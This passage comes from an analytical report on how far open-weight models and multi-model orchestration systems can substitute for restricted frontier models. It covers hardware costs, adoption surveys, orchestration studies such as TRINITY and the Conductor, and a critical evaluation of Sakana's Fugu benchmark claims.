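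Buying hardware makes sense for heavy, steady use. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) looks for the point at which the total cost of owning equals the total cost of a paid service. With constant monthly costs, this is

months to break even = hardware cost ÷ (monthly service bill − monthly running cost).

The study put the hardware for Kimi K2, an earlier model with a trillion parameters, at $240,000. If the hardware costs $2,000 a month to run and replaces a monthly service bill of $12,000, it pays for itself in 24 months. If the company also needs an engineer at $15,000 a month, the hardware never pays for itself, because the monthly costs exceed the bill it replaces.

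Hardware can also become too small before it has paid for itself. The study's machine has sixteen chips with a total of 1.28 TB of memory, but Kimi K3 needs 1.4 TB even at 4 bits. Someone who bought the machine in 2025 would have had to add chips in 2026 or choose a smaller model.

Closed models still cost more than open-weight ones of similar ability. Mozilla found in September 2026 that the best open-weight model scored two points below Claude Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index at 30% of its list price. It scored three points below the leading closed model at 60% of that model's price. Price per token is an imperfect guide to the cost of a task, because one model may use more tokens than another for the same work.

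Open-weight prices can rise too. On 16 August DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, the first increase in an open model's list price that Mozilla recorded. Rival hosts can offer the same weights, so the developer of an open-weight model has less power to raise prices than the only seller of a closed one.

### Why open models reach production less often

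Many developers try open models without putting them into production. In May 2026, Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. According to SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, 51% of those using open models ran them in production, compared with 63% of those using closed models.

The difference was greatest in large companies. Among the 954 professional developers in the survey, production rates for closed models rose from 54% at small businesses to 73% at companies with more than 1,000 employees, while rates for open models stayed between 53% and 57%. SlashData concludes that money and expertise can't be the main obstacle, because large companies have more of both.

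That conclusion is plausible, but the survey does not fully support it. Many developers used both kinds of model, and some of them may deliberately experiment with an open model and sell a product built on a closed one. Large companies may also prefer closed models because the suppliers provide security certification and privacy terms as standard, an advantage Mozilla acknowledges.

Users of open models most often complained about infrastructure costs (27%), followed by security and compliance (26%), maintenance (24%) and difficult deployment (23%). Only 17% said the models were not good enough. Cost and compliance do not explain why people leave, since Mozilla found that those who had abandoned open models mentioned them about as often as those who stayed. Those who left mentioned operational problems more often. A hosting company can take over much of this operational work.

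The survey probably overstates how often a team would give up after losing access to a closed model, because most of the developers surveyed could return to a closed model whenever an open one caused problems. A team without that choice has a stronger reason to solve the problems, but doing so may still take months, adding to the delay the restriction causes.

### Who can use the substitute

| User | Most practical way to run it | Best model within reach | Main obstacle |
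|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | Hosting company, or a gaming chip for private work | The strongest through a host; up to about 60 billion parameters at home | Weaker models at home |
| Company | Hosting company | The strongest | Reliable operation and rules about data |
| Well-funded group | Own or rented eight-chip server | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, possibly Kimi K3 | Skilled staff |
| State | Its own cluster | The strongest, for many users | Supply of chips |

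A hobbyist willing to use a hosting service can get access to a model as good as a large company's for a few dollars. Running one at home is possible but slow. Alpha Insights reports that in January 2026 the developer Alex Cheema ran Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, on two Mac Studio computers with 512 GB of memory each. The model produced 24 tokens a second, so an agent writing 100,000 tokens would take about 70 minutes. K3 would not fit on those two machines.

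In *Open-weight AI models are getting cheaper and better*, Falconer (2026), an executive at the software company Confluent, says most companies should also use a host unless AI is central to their business and they have the scale and expertise to run it themselves. Falconer makes an exception for fields such as healthcare and finance, where a company often can't send data to an outside service. Such a company needs its own machines or private cloud servers, and must do the safety work that the supplier of a closed model would otherwise do.

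Well-funded groups matter most for a restriction meant to prevent misuse. A group with a few skilled engineers and less than a million dollars a year can rent an eight-chip server and run V4-Pro without the model's developer or a model host seeing the requests. The cost may deter a lone criminal but not a large criminal organisation.

A national government can afford much more. At the November price, renting 64 B300 chips would cost about $6 million a year. Getting the chips may be harder, especially for a country subject to export controls.

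Having enough hardware to run any open-weight model may not make up for losing access to a better restricted one. In *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community*, Fleming, Hackett and colleagues (2026) see clear advantages for American physicists in hosting open models at research institutions, including lower prices, better control of data and hardware that can also do other scientific work. But they find these models noticeably less useful for theoretical physics and conclude that researchers limited to them would be at a disadvantage.

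## Estimating what orchestration adds to the models beneath it

In the best-documented tests, a trained orchestration layer scored on average two or three points out of 100 higher than the best single model it could call. Untrained or badly matched designs often scored below a single model. The gain depends mainly on whether anyone can tell a right answer from a wrong one and whether the models make different mistakes.

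### Four ways to combine models

Routing sends each request to the model most likely to handle it well. Suppose half of a company's requests are for programming and half for translation. Model A succeeds at 80% of the programming and 50% of the translation, and model B does the reverse. Either model alone would succeed 65% of the time, while a perfect router would reach 80%. A router that picks the wrong model for one request in five would reach 74%.

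With sampling, the orchestration layer collects several answers to the same question, from one or more models, and selects one of them. It can take a majority vote or apply a check, such as running each proposed program against a set of tests.

The orchestration layer can also divide a task, giving each part to a suitable model and assembling the results. Suppose a task needs both a plan and a program. Model A gets 90% of plans and 60% of programs right, and model B gets 60% of plans and 90% of programs right. Either model alone completes 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of tasks, but if A writes the plan and B writes the program, they complete 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. The advantage disappears if a third of the plans lose something essential when they are passed from A to B.

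Finally, one model can check another's work and send it back for revision. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and a checker accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones. If each rejected answer gets one new attempt, again with a 60% chance of success, the system is right 76.8% of the time. If the checker rejects only 20% of wrong answers, perhaps because it makes the same mistakes as the solver, that figure falls to 62.4%.

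### What a reliable check is worth

Suppose three models each solve 60% of a set of yes-or-no problems, and their mistakes are independent. Then

at least one model is right: 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6%

the majority is right: 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 64.8%.

Voting scores less than five points higher than a single model, although the answers voted on almost always include a right one. A perfect check would add another 28.8 points.

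Real checks are imperfect. The three models all give the right answer to 21.6% of the problems and all give the wrong one to 6.4%, so a check can help only with the remaining 72%, where they disagree. If the check picks the right answer in a share *q* of those cases,

accuracy = 21.6% + 72% × *q*.

A check that is right 80% of the time brings the total to 79.2%. A check that is right less than 60% of the time does worse than a vote, and one that is right less than about 53% of the time does worse than one model alone.

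With a good check, a weaker model can also compensate by making more attempts. A model with a 30% chance of solving a problem on each try has a 65.7% chance of solving it within three tries. But a benchmark score of 30% may mean that the model always solves 30% of the problems and never solves the others, in which case more tries add nothing.

The checker does not always have to be a frontier model. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) gave open models a set of specialised prompts for checking proofs and combined the results. This raised their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to accuracy on valid and invalid proofs, by up to 9.1%, and in several cases brought smaller models level with frontier ones.

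Router developers often quote the share of questions that at least one model got right as the ceiling for their system. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) explains that this figure is biased upwards, because picking the best result after the fact also favors lucky results. In the example above, the apparent ceiling is 93.6%. But if all three models have the same 60% chance on every problem, a router that must choose one before seeing any answers can't do better than 60%.

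### How shared mistakes shrink the gain

Models trained on similar data tend to fail on the same problems. A simple way to represent this is to assume that all three models give the same answer on a share *r* of the problems, with a 60% chance of being right, and answer independently on the rest. The correlation between any two models' successes is then also *r*.

| Correlation *r* | At least one right | Majority right | Value of a perfect check |
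|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.6% | 64.8% | 28.8 points |
| 0.25 | 85.2% | 63.6% | 21.6 points |
| 0.5 | 76.8% | 62.4% | 14.4 points |
| 0.75 | 68.4% | 61.2% | 7.2 points |
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 0 points |

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasts on 568 questions, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Forecasts can be wrong by different amounts, so this figure is only a rough guide to *r*. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors, as did models with the same developer or underlying design. A pool of the strongest models may therefore be less varied than its number of suppliers suggests.

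A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model when models make the same mistakes. In the benchmark *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. When models failed on a question, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model chose the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but if each question had four options, 15 models guessing at random would include the right answer 98.7% of the time.

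The correlation between a weaker model's attempts can determine whether it is an adequate substitute. On CAISI's program-rewriting test, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. GLM-5.2 would reach 80% with three independent attempts and a check that always recognized a correct solution. If the correlation between attempts were 0.75, three attempts would bring it to only 51%.

### TRINITY

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *TRINITY*, developed a very small coordinator at Sakana AI. It consists of an open-weight language model with 0.6 billion parameters and a small added layer, and the researchers trained fewer than 20,000 of its numbers. A run goes as follows:

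1. The coordinator reads the user's question and everything the other models have written so far.
2. The added layer turns the coordinator's internal state into ten scores, seven for the options in the worker pool and three for possible roles.
3. The software sends the question and transcript to the chosen model, with instructions for the chosen role. A thinker plans, a worker produces a solution, and a verifier accepts it or asks for a revision.
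4. The run ends when a verifier accepts the solution, or after five turns.

The software ignores any text the coordinator generates, so the coordinator only has to choose well. Its pool contained three closed models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) and three much weaker open-weight models. One of the open-weight models counted twice because it could run with or without extended reasoning.

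Xu and colleagues trained the coordinator with an evolutionary method. In each round they created about 32 slightly different versions, ran each one 16 times (about 512 complete runs in total) and counted the right answers. They then averaged the best versions, giving more weight to the better ones, and started the next round from the result. The only feedback this method requires is whether the final answer was right. Training on examples of the best choice at every step would have taken more than 80 billion model calls for five-turn tasks.

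| Test | TRINITY | Best result from a single model |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming), full-length answers | 86.2% | GPT-5: 83.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 76.8% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 75.3% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 50.0% | Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5: 46.7% |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 35.8% | Claude Sonnet 4: 35.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 91.6% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, vote of five answers: 91.6% |

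These gains are modest. AIME has only 30 questions, so TRINITY's lead there amounts to one question. On MMLU, a vote among five Gemini answers did just as well. All the results except the first come from runs that limited each model to about 4,000 tokens and minimal reasoning, so the single models scored far below their best. GPT-5 scores about 91% on AIME when it can reason at length.

The experiments show that the choice of model and the choice of role both matter. TRINITY averaged 70.4 on its four main tests under the token limit, compared with 67.0 without roles and 66.0 when GPT-5 filled every role. Training mattered even more, because the average was 53.8 when the researchers only instructed Gemini 2.5 Pro to coordinate the same pool.

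On LiveCodeBench, TRINITY's trained coordinator stopped using the open-weight models. TRINITY's best-known result therefore comes from combining three closed models, and it would not have achieved that result if access to those models had been restricted.

### The Conductor

Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, gave the same worker pool to a larger coordinator with 7 billion parameters. TRINITY chooses one model and role at a time, whereas the Conductor writes a whole workflow of up to five steps in advance. It outputs three lists: the model for each step, the instruction for that model, and the earlier answers the model will see. For one programming problem, the Conductor had one model devise an efficient algorithm, then gave that answer to another model to implement in Python.

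The researchers trained the Conductor by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well. They used 960 problems from mathematics, programming and general reasoning. For each problem the Conductor wrote 64 workflows, and the software ran them all. A workflow earned 1 point for a right final answer, 0.5 for a wrong one and 0 if the software could not read it. The training favoured workflows that scored above the average for their problem. It ran for 200 rounds and used about 51,000 workflows.

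With full-length reasoning, the Conductor averaged 77.3 on seven tests, against 74.8 for GPT-5, the best single model overall. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat GPT-5 on two of the tests, and simply using the best model for each test would have averaged 75.8. That accounts for 1.0 of the 2.5-point gain, and the Conductor's finer choices and instructions account for the rest.

Most of the benefit came from using different models. On three tests that the Conductor had not trained on, GPT-5 averaged 68.6 alone and 69.8 when it carried out every step of the Conductor's workflows. The average rose to 72.9 with the full pool of models.

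A larger pool can also lower scores. Nielsen and colleagues replaced the Conductor with an untrained GPT-5 and gave it all seven workers. This setup averaged 60.0 on four tests, while GPT-5 alone averaged 72.2. The score fell partly because GPT-5 gave important jobs, such as the final check, to weak models that then broke the required answer format. Restricting the pool to the three closed models raised the average to 70.0, still below GPT-5 alone. The trained Conductor averaged 75.6.

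### ToolOrchestra and the cost of an answer

Orchestration can also save money by reserving the expensive model for the steps that need it. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter coordinator at NVIDIA to call web search, a program for running code, and a mixture of closed and open-weight models. They rewarded it for right answers and penalised it for cost and delay.

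On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, the coordinator scored 37.1%, against 35.1% for GPT-5 with search and code tools. Averaged over this test and a fact-finding test, the coordinator cost 9.2 cents a question and took 8 minutes, compared with 30.2 cents and 20 minutes for GPT-5. On a third test, a customer service simulation, it scored higher than GPT-5 alone while calling GPT-5 in only about 40% of its steps.

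Even so, much of the ability came from GPT-5. An untrained open-weight model with 8 billion parameters scored 4.7% on Humanity's Last Exam with search and code tools, and 30.6% once it could also call GPT-5 and the other models. GPT-5's own score fell from 35.1% to 21.2% when Su and colleagues let it delegate, because it passed most of the work to the weaker GPT-5-mini.

The trained coordinator did worse when given a pool of unfamiliar models that did not include GPT-5. Its score dropped from 37.1% to 22.0% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 80.2% to 48.8% on customer service, though it still beat the other coordinators given that pool. The test changed all the models at once, so the loss of GPT-5 may not explain the whole drop, but the result suggests that good coordination may not make up for a missing frontier model.

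### When several agents do worse than one

A multi-agent system runs several copies of a model, or several different models, each with its own context and instructions. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, covering nine models and six benchmarks. The tools, prompts and maximum total number of steps were the same throughout.

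| Type of task | Change in score from using a team |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | Up to 80.8% higher |
| Web research | 35% lower to 9% higher |
| Office tasks | 11% lower to 6% higher |
| Fixing software faults | 2% to 15% lower |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 39% to 70% lower |

The percentages are relative to the single agent's score. In financial analysis, the best kind of team raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%.

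The differences between tasks follow from how easily the work divides. One financial agent can read regulatory filings while another searches the news, without either waiting for the other. Crafting an object in Minecraft takes a few steps, and each depends on the one before. A single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and made the object. A team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to the inventory and a third to the crafting, though only the third job was necessary. The team used much of its fixed budget on messages.

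Kim and colleagues also found that teams of agents tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Better models leave fewer mistakes for a team to correct, but the overhead of coordination remains. The threshold is only a rough guide. The researchers' statistical model correctly predicted the best design for 87% of held-out configurations, but it explained only 37% of the variation in scores, and the software benchmarks used just 20 tasks per configuration.

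Software that designs its own teams has an even poorer record. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six such systems in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, comparing them with asking one model five times and taking the majority answer. The majority answer was generally more accurate, often at less than a tenth of the cost. Orchestration also did not make up for a weaker generation of model, since GPT-5 with five samples beat the most sophisticated teams built from the older GPT-4o while using less than half as many tokens.

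There were two exceptions. Teams built from GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro gained substantially on the mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. A team that Jwalapuram and colleagues designed by hand for a financial puzzle with clearly separable parts also generally beat both the automatic teams and the simple vote. Ordinary code coordinated that team and made the final comparison, so the models had fewer chances to introduce errors. This design did not help GPT-4o, whose own reasoning was too weak.

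These results conflict less with TRINITY and the Conductor than they appear to, because Kim and Jwalapuram and their colleagues built each team from copies of a single model, which tend to share the same blind spots. The Conductor also gained little when GPT-5 did all the work. The negative results are therefore strong evidence against adding more copies of one model, but weaker evidence against combining different models.

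### Comparing systems at equal cost

A system that calls five models should at least beat one model given the same total budget. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) describes this as a choice between scaling out (running more agents) and scaling up (giving one agent more computation). In the earlier example, three models at 60% reach 64.8% by voting. If one model would reach 70% when given three times as long to reason, voting is a worse use of the budget.

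Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, made this comparison for questions that require several linked facts. With the same number of reasoning tokens, a single agent did as well as a team or better. They explain this with the data processing inequality, a result from information theory by which processing a message cannot add information about its source. An agent that reads another agent's summary therefore gets only the information about the original documents that the summary contains, whereas a single agent can go back to them. A team can do as well when the single agent uses a long context poorly or when the team gets more computation.

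Comparisons at similar budgets give mixed results:

| Study | What the single model received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Five times the output limit | TRINITY ahead, 70.4 to 67.6 |
| Nielsen and colleagues | Five answers and a vote | Conductor ahead, 93.1% to 91.3%, at about two-thirds of the cost |
| Tran and Kiela | The same number of reasoning tokens | Single agent equal or better |
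| Kim and colleagues | The same maximum number of steps | Depends on the task |
| Jwalapuram and colleagues | Five answers and a vote, often under a tenth of the team's cost | Single model usually better |

On MMLU, the Conductor cost 0.9 cents a question, while five answers from GPT-5 cost 1.4 cents. One GPT-5 answer would have cost about 0.3 cents and was right 89.8% of the time under the same limits. A user would pay roughly three times as much for the Conductor as for one GPT-5 answer and gain three percentage points of accuracy, which is worthwhile for a medical question but probably not for sorting email.

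Adding agents eventually becomes inefficient, even when the work divides well. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent in building web applications was lowest with about eight agents, while total use kept rising beyond that. For agents that deal directly with users, *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) concludes that a single agent should be the default unless there is evidence for using several. That rule is sensible for other work too, since a single agent is simpler and usually cheaper.

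### Pools made only of open-weight models

After a restriction, a pool with no closed models is the most secure. Nielsen and colleagues briefly retrained the Conductor to work with whatever models were available, then limited it to the open-weight ones. With only those models, it beat Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10%. This shows that weaker models can outperform a stronger one when coordinated, but the test had the same tight limits on output and reasoning as most of TRINITY's results, and Sonnet was the weakest of the three closed models in the full pool.

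*Maestro* (2026) used open models for both the coordinator and the workers. Many workers were small models specialized in tasks such as reading charts or medical images, and the system called only one at each step. *Maestro* reports that the system matched or exceeded GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with far fewer total parameters. GPT-5 was nine months old by then, so the system had caught up with a former frontier model, as the best single open-weight models had also done.

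Open-weight models can solve some tasks that closed ones fail. In *FindStatBench* (2026), a test of writing programs for combinatorial mathematics, the share of tasks that at least one model solved rose by 11.25 percentage points when seven open-weight models were added to four closed ones. Some of that increase may be luck, for the reason given above, and a router would have to choose the right model for each task to achieve it.

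For some work, a pool of only open-weight models performs almost as well as one that also includes closed models. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) split the task of writing detection rules from cyberattack reports into stages, and different models led at different stages. On every measure, the best open-weight and best closed models scored within 0.04 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1. Routing each stage to the best open-weight model would therefore score at most 0.04 lower at any stage than choosing from both kinds of model.

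Two weaknesses could limit open-only pools elsewhere. First, their members may be too similar. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) found that open-weight models behaved alike in decisions about cancer treatment, with pairwise agreement above 0.77. Second, the pool needs a good coordinator. In *SwarmBench* (2026), which tests models as coordinators of many agents, the closed GPT-5.4 was best at six of eight tasks, while the open models did well on some tasks and poorly on others. One solution is to train a small coordinator, as Sakana AI and NVIDIA did, but this takes skill and many thousands of runs.

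### When to expect a gain

Three conditions make a useful gain likely:

- **Answers that can be checked.** A program can pass or fail its tests, and a harness that looks for software flaws can confirm some of its reports by reproducing a crash. Legal advice or a long-range forecast offers no such test.
- **Models that fail differently.** The way to find out is to run the models on the same sample of real tasks and count how often one succeeds where another fails. Different brand names are not enough.
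- **Tasks that separate.** Reading 40 contracts divides easily among agents. Negotiating one contract, where each concession depends on the last, does not.

A task that meets none of these conditions is a poor candidate for orchestration, however many models the user can call. Even when a task meets all three, it is worth comparing orchestration with the best available single model on the same budget, because a weak worker or untrained coordinator can cancel the benefit.

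People with approved access to a restricted model can orchestrate it too. According to Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026), Fugu, which builds on TRINITY, leaves Claude Fable 5 and Mythos Preview out of its worker pool because the public could not use them.

Suppose outsiders have three independent models that each solve 60% of yes-or-no problems, while insiders have three that each solve 65%:

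| Method | Outsiders | Insiders | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 60.0% | 65.0% | 5.0 points |
| Majority vote of three | 64.8% | 71.8% | 7.0 points |
| Three answers and a perfect check | 93.6% | 95.7% | 2.1 points |

The outsiders almost match one restricted model by voting, but the gap widens if the insiders vote too. With a perfect check, both groups come close to the maximum and the gap narrows. There is some empirical evidence that a gap persists. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) compared teams of 16 agents and found that a team using the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2 reached 95% of the quality of one using Claude Sonnet 4.6, at about a twenty-fourth of the price. On a second set of tasks, where both teams scored lower, the DeepSeek team was slightly ahead, though the difference could be chance.

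The remaining gap matters mainly if the restriction is meant to preserve a lead, which orchestration may leave intact or even increase.

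## Checking a claim to match a restricted model: Sakana Fugu

On 22 June 2026, ten days after a US order took Claude Fable 5 offline, the Tokyo company Sakana AI launched an orchestration product called Fugu. In its launch announcement, *Sakana Fugu*, the company promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls" and claimed that the stronger version, Fugu Ultra, matched Fable 5 and Claude Mythos Preview on demanding tests, although neither was among the models it coordinated.

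If that were true, restricting the best American models would achieve little, because most of the people cut off could buy the same ability from Japan. The published results support a weaker claim. Fugu Ultra beat the best model in its own pool by a few points on most tests, but it trailed Fable 5 on a major programming test. At launch it also relied on three closed American models that the US government could have restricted.

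### How the two products work

Plain Fugu, the faster product, is a router that builds on TRINITY. Like TRINITY, it uses its coordinating model's internal state to choose a worker, but it assigns no roles, which keeps the delay small. In a long task, it chooses again at every step. In one test run that Sakana AI describes, Fugu had GPT-5.5 start merging two versions of a program, then switched to Claude Opus 4.8 when the versions conflicted.

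Sakana trained this router in two stages. First it ran every worker several times on a large set of questions with known answers and calculated each worker's average score, *r*, on each question. It converted the scores into target shares:

share for worker *j* = e^(*r*ⱼ/τ) ÷ the sum of e^(*r*/τ) over all workers.

The setting τ determines how strongly the best worker dominates. Suppose three workers solve a question 90%, 60% and 30% of the time. With τ at 0.3, the router learns to favour them in the proportions 67%, 24% and 9%. From these shares, the router can also learn when two workers are almost equally good, which it could not do if a simpler method labelled the first worker right and the others wrong.

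The second stage trained the router on complete programming jobs, in which a model edits files, runs commands and reacts to errors. Sakana used TRINITY's evolutionary method, with a reward of 1 for a finished job and 0 otherwise. The router could then learn about weaknesses that single questions don't reveal, since some models plan well but use tools unreliably.

Fugu Ultra is slower and builds on the Conductor. Like the Conductor, it writes workflows of up to five steps. Sakana trained it with the same kind of reinforcement learning, on a mix of public data and simulated jobs.

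The main addition lets several workers use tools in the same job. Sakana found that when later workers could see everything the first one had done, they tended to follow its path and added little. Fugu Ultra therefore hides each worker's actions from the others within a workflow and passes on only selected answers. In a longer conversation, workers can see what happened in earlier workflows, so they don't have to repeat searches.

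One example shows why it can help to have a second model check the work. GPT-5.5 built a small server for distributing software, tested it and got a response. Opus 4.8 then found that the response had come from a leftover process, not the new server. GPT-5.5 used that finding to complete the job.

### Fugu against the models in its pool

The technical report names three members of the worker pool: GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 from Anthropic and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google. The last column of the table below gives the best score of these three.

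| Test | Task | Fugu Ultra | Fugu | Best named worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Solving problems in real software | 73.7 | 59.0 | Opus 4.8: 69.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Working through text commands | 82.1 | 80.2 | GPT-5.5: 78.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming puzzles | 93.2 | 92.9 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 88.5 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Harder programming puzzles | 90.8 | 87.8 | GPT-5.5: 88.4 |
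| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard questions from many fields | 50.0 | 47.2 | Opus 4.8: 49.8 |
| CharXiv Reasoning | Interpreting charts | 86.6 | 85.1 | Opus 4.8: 84.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 95.5 | 95.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 94.3 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 58.7 | 60.1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 58.9 |
| τ³ Banking | Customer service at a bank | 20.6 | 21.7 | Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5: 20.6 |
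| Long Context Reasoning | Reasoning about long documents | 73.3 | 74.7 | GPT-5.5: 74.3 |
| MRCRv2 | Retrieving details from long texts | 93.6 | 86.6 | GPT-5.5: 94.8 |

Fugu Ultra beat the best worker on seven tests, tied on one and lost on three. Its clearest gains were in programming. On Humanity's Last Exam it led by only 0.2 points, or about five of the 2,500 questions. On long-context retrieval it would have scored higher by sending every task to GPT-5.5.

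Averaging the eleven tests gives a rough idea of what the orchestration added. GPT-5.5, the best single model overall, averaged 70.5, and Fugu Ultra averaged 74.4. A customer who used the best worker for each test would have averaged 72.8. Model choice therefore accounts for about 60% of Fugu Ultra's lead, although a customer would have to know the best choice in advance.

Plain Fugu averaged 71.9, but on SWE-Bench Pro it scored 59.0, almost the same as GPT-5.5's 58.6 and ten points below Opus 4.8, which is one of the models in Fugu's pool. A company that bought plain Fugu for software maintenance would have done much better with Opus alone.

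Sakana also tested Fugu Ultra on automated AI research. Each system ran 123 experiments to improve the training of a small language model, and Sakana repeated the process three times. The score measures how badly the trained model predicts text, so lower is better. Fugu Ultra averaged 0.9774 and the runner-up 0.9781, a difference of 0.0007. The standard deviation between runs was 0.0019 for Fugu Ultra and 0.0011 for the runner-up. With so few runs and such a small lead, another three runs could easily have reversed the order. Sakana says Fugu Ultra also improved consistency, but the runner-up's results varied less.

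Some other demonstrations show larger gains. In one, Sakana asked each system to write a program that works out the reading order of scattered characters in classical Japanese letters. On 25 pages, Fugu Ultra's program scored 0.776 out of 1, compared with 0.642 for the best single model and 0.473 for plain Fugu. The chess games are much weaker evidence, since Sakana selected four as illustrations and gives no overall win rate.

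None of these demonstrations included Fable 5 or Mythos Preview. Sakana also hid the names of the three competing models and changed their labels between examples, so readers can't tell whether the same model was always the closest rival. The demonstrations may suggest that orchestration helped, but they provide no evidence that Fugu Ultra equalled a restricted model.

### Fugu against Fable 5 and Mythos Preview

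For the two restricted models, Sakana used Anthropic's published scores where it could and public leaderboard scores otherwise. When both models had a score on the same test, it used the higher one. This made the comparison harder for Fugu, but Sakana was still comparing its own measurements with somebody else's.

The results were mixed. Both Fugu products scored higher than the Anthropic models on GPQA Diamond, but scores on that test were already near the maximum, and even the weakest of the three named workers scored 92.0. On SWE-Bench Pro, Fable 5 scored 80.3%, according to Build Fast with AI's *Fugu Ultra review*, a blog post that treats the direction of Sakana's results as credible but the exact margins as uncertain. Fugu Ultra scored 73.7, which closed about 40% of the 11-point gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. This is a useful improvement for someone who has lost Fable 5, but Fugu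 Ultra still falls well short of matching it in software work.

The testing conditions also differed in ways that could have changed the margins. On SWE-Bench Pro, Sakana ran Fugu in a deliberately simple harness and allowed up to 1,000 steps, while every competing score came from the model's developer. The difference in harness could account for part of Fugu's 4.5-point lead over Opus 4.8, though Sakana got consistent results for Fugu with a second harness. The Terminal-Bench comparison is better controlled, because Sakana used the same harness for Fugu as for the published scores wherever such scores existed.

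Differences in grading are easier to miss. Sakana found that the standard software for LiveCodeBench and SciCode rejected some correct programs. It fixed these faults before testing Fugu but took the competing models' scores from outside leaderboards. If the leaderboards had not made equivalent fixes, Fugu received credit for answers that would have been marked wrong for its rivals. Sakana ran the competing models itself on LiveCodeBench Pro, so Fugu Ultra's 2.4-point lead there is more trustworthy than its 4.7-point lead on LiveCodeBench.

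Sakana ran the single models at maximum reasoning effort, but Fugu Ultra can still use more effort in total because it can call several models at maximum effort for one request and have one check another. The technical report doesn't compare Fugu Ultra with a single model given the same total budget, and it gives no cost per task. Customers paid $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, but those prices don't show how many tokens Fugu Ultra uses per task.

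Even a fair comparison on these eleven tests could overstate how well one system replaces another elsewhere. JFinBench, which Sakana published in November, is an example. It contains 321 questions from the 2026 editions of six Japanese financial exams, and Sakana AI (2026) ran each of 12 models on it three times. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro had reportedly equalled GPT-6 Astra on major benchmarks, but it trailed by about ten points on these exams. Most failures came from gaps in knowledge of Japanese rules, not from poor arithmetic. A Japanese accounting firm would have learned little about this weakness from a programming test.

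### Outside tests and later versions

The first outside tests were less favourable than Sakana's. According to The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* (2026), the AI researcher Ethan Mollick found Fugu Ultra "incredibly slow", with the usual coding tests taking 30 minutes. He thought the results were fine but worse than Fable's. Another user used up a five-hour allowance on one request for a game, which then needed seven or eight rounds of repairs before it ran.

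Other users had better experiences. Several developers thought Fugu's code reviews were about as good as those of Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. One tester had Fugu Ultra and Opus 4.8 each copy a simple video game. The tester preferred Opus's game, but Fugu Ultra took 22 minutes and cost $7.32, while Opus took 79 minutes and cost $37.85.

These are informal trials by a few people in the first two days, and several involved games or visual simulations. Fable 5 was also offline, so anyone comparing the two had to rely on earlier results. But the trials do cover whether a game looks good and is pleasant to play, which Sakana's tests mostly leave out. A program can't easily judge these qualities, though it can check whether a software fault has been fixed. Sakana trained Fugu largely on tasks with outcomes a program can check, which may be why users found it better at reviewing code than at designing interfaces.

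Sakana has since released stronger versions. Sakana AI's *Announcing Fugu-Ultra v1.1 and Claude Code interface for Fugu* reports gains of up to 7.9 points over the first version and claims that v1.1 beats Fable 5 on complex coding and reasoning, still without Fable in the pool. All the figures came from Sakana, and nobody had independently verified them when The Decoder's *Sakana claims its AI model router Fugu Ultra v1.1 now beats Fable* appeared.

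By early December the current version was Fugu Ultra v2.0. Sakana AI's product page, *Sakana Fugu*, lists it as best or joint-best on five of eight benchmarks. One of the five is Sakana's internal test of its own programming work, which outsiders can't repeat. None of the five was among the eleven tests in June, so these results don't show whether v2.0 fixed the earlier version's weaknesses.

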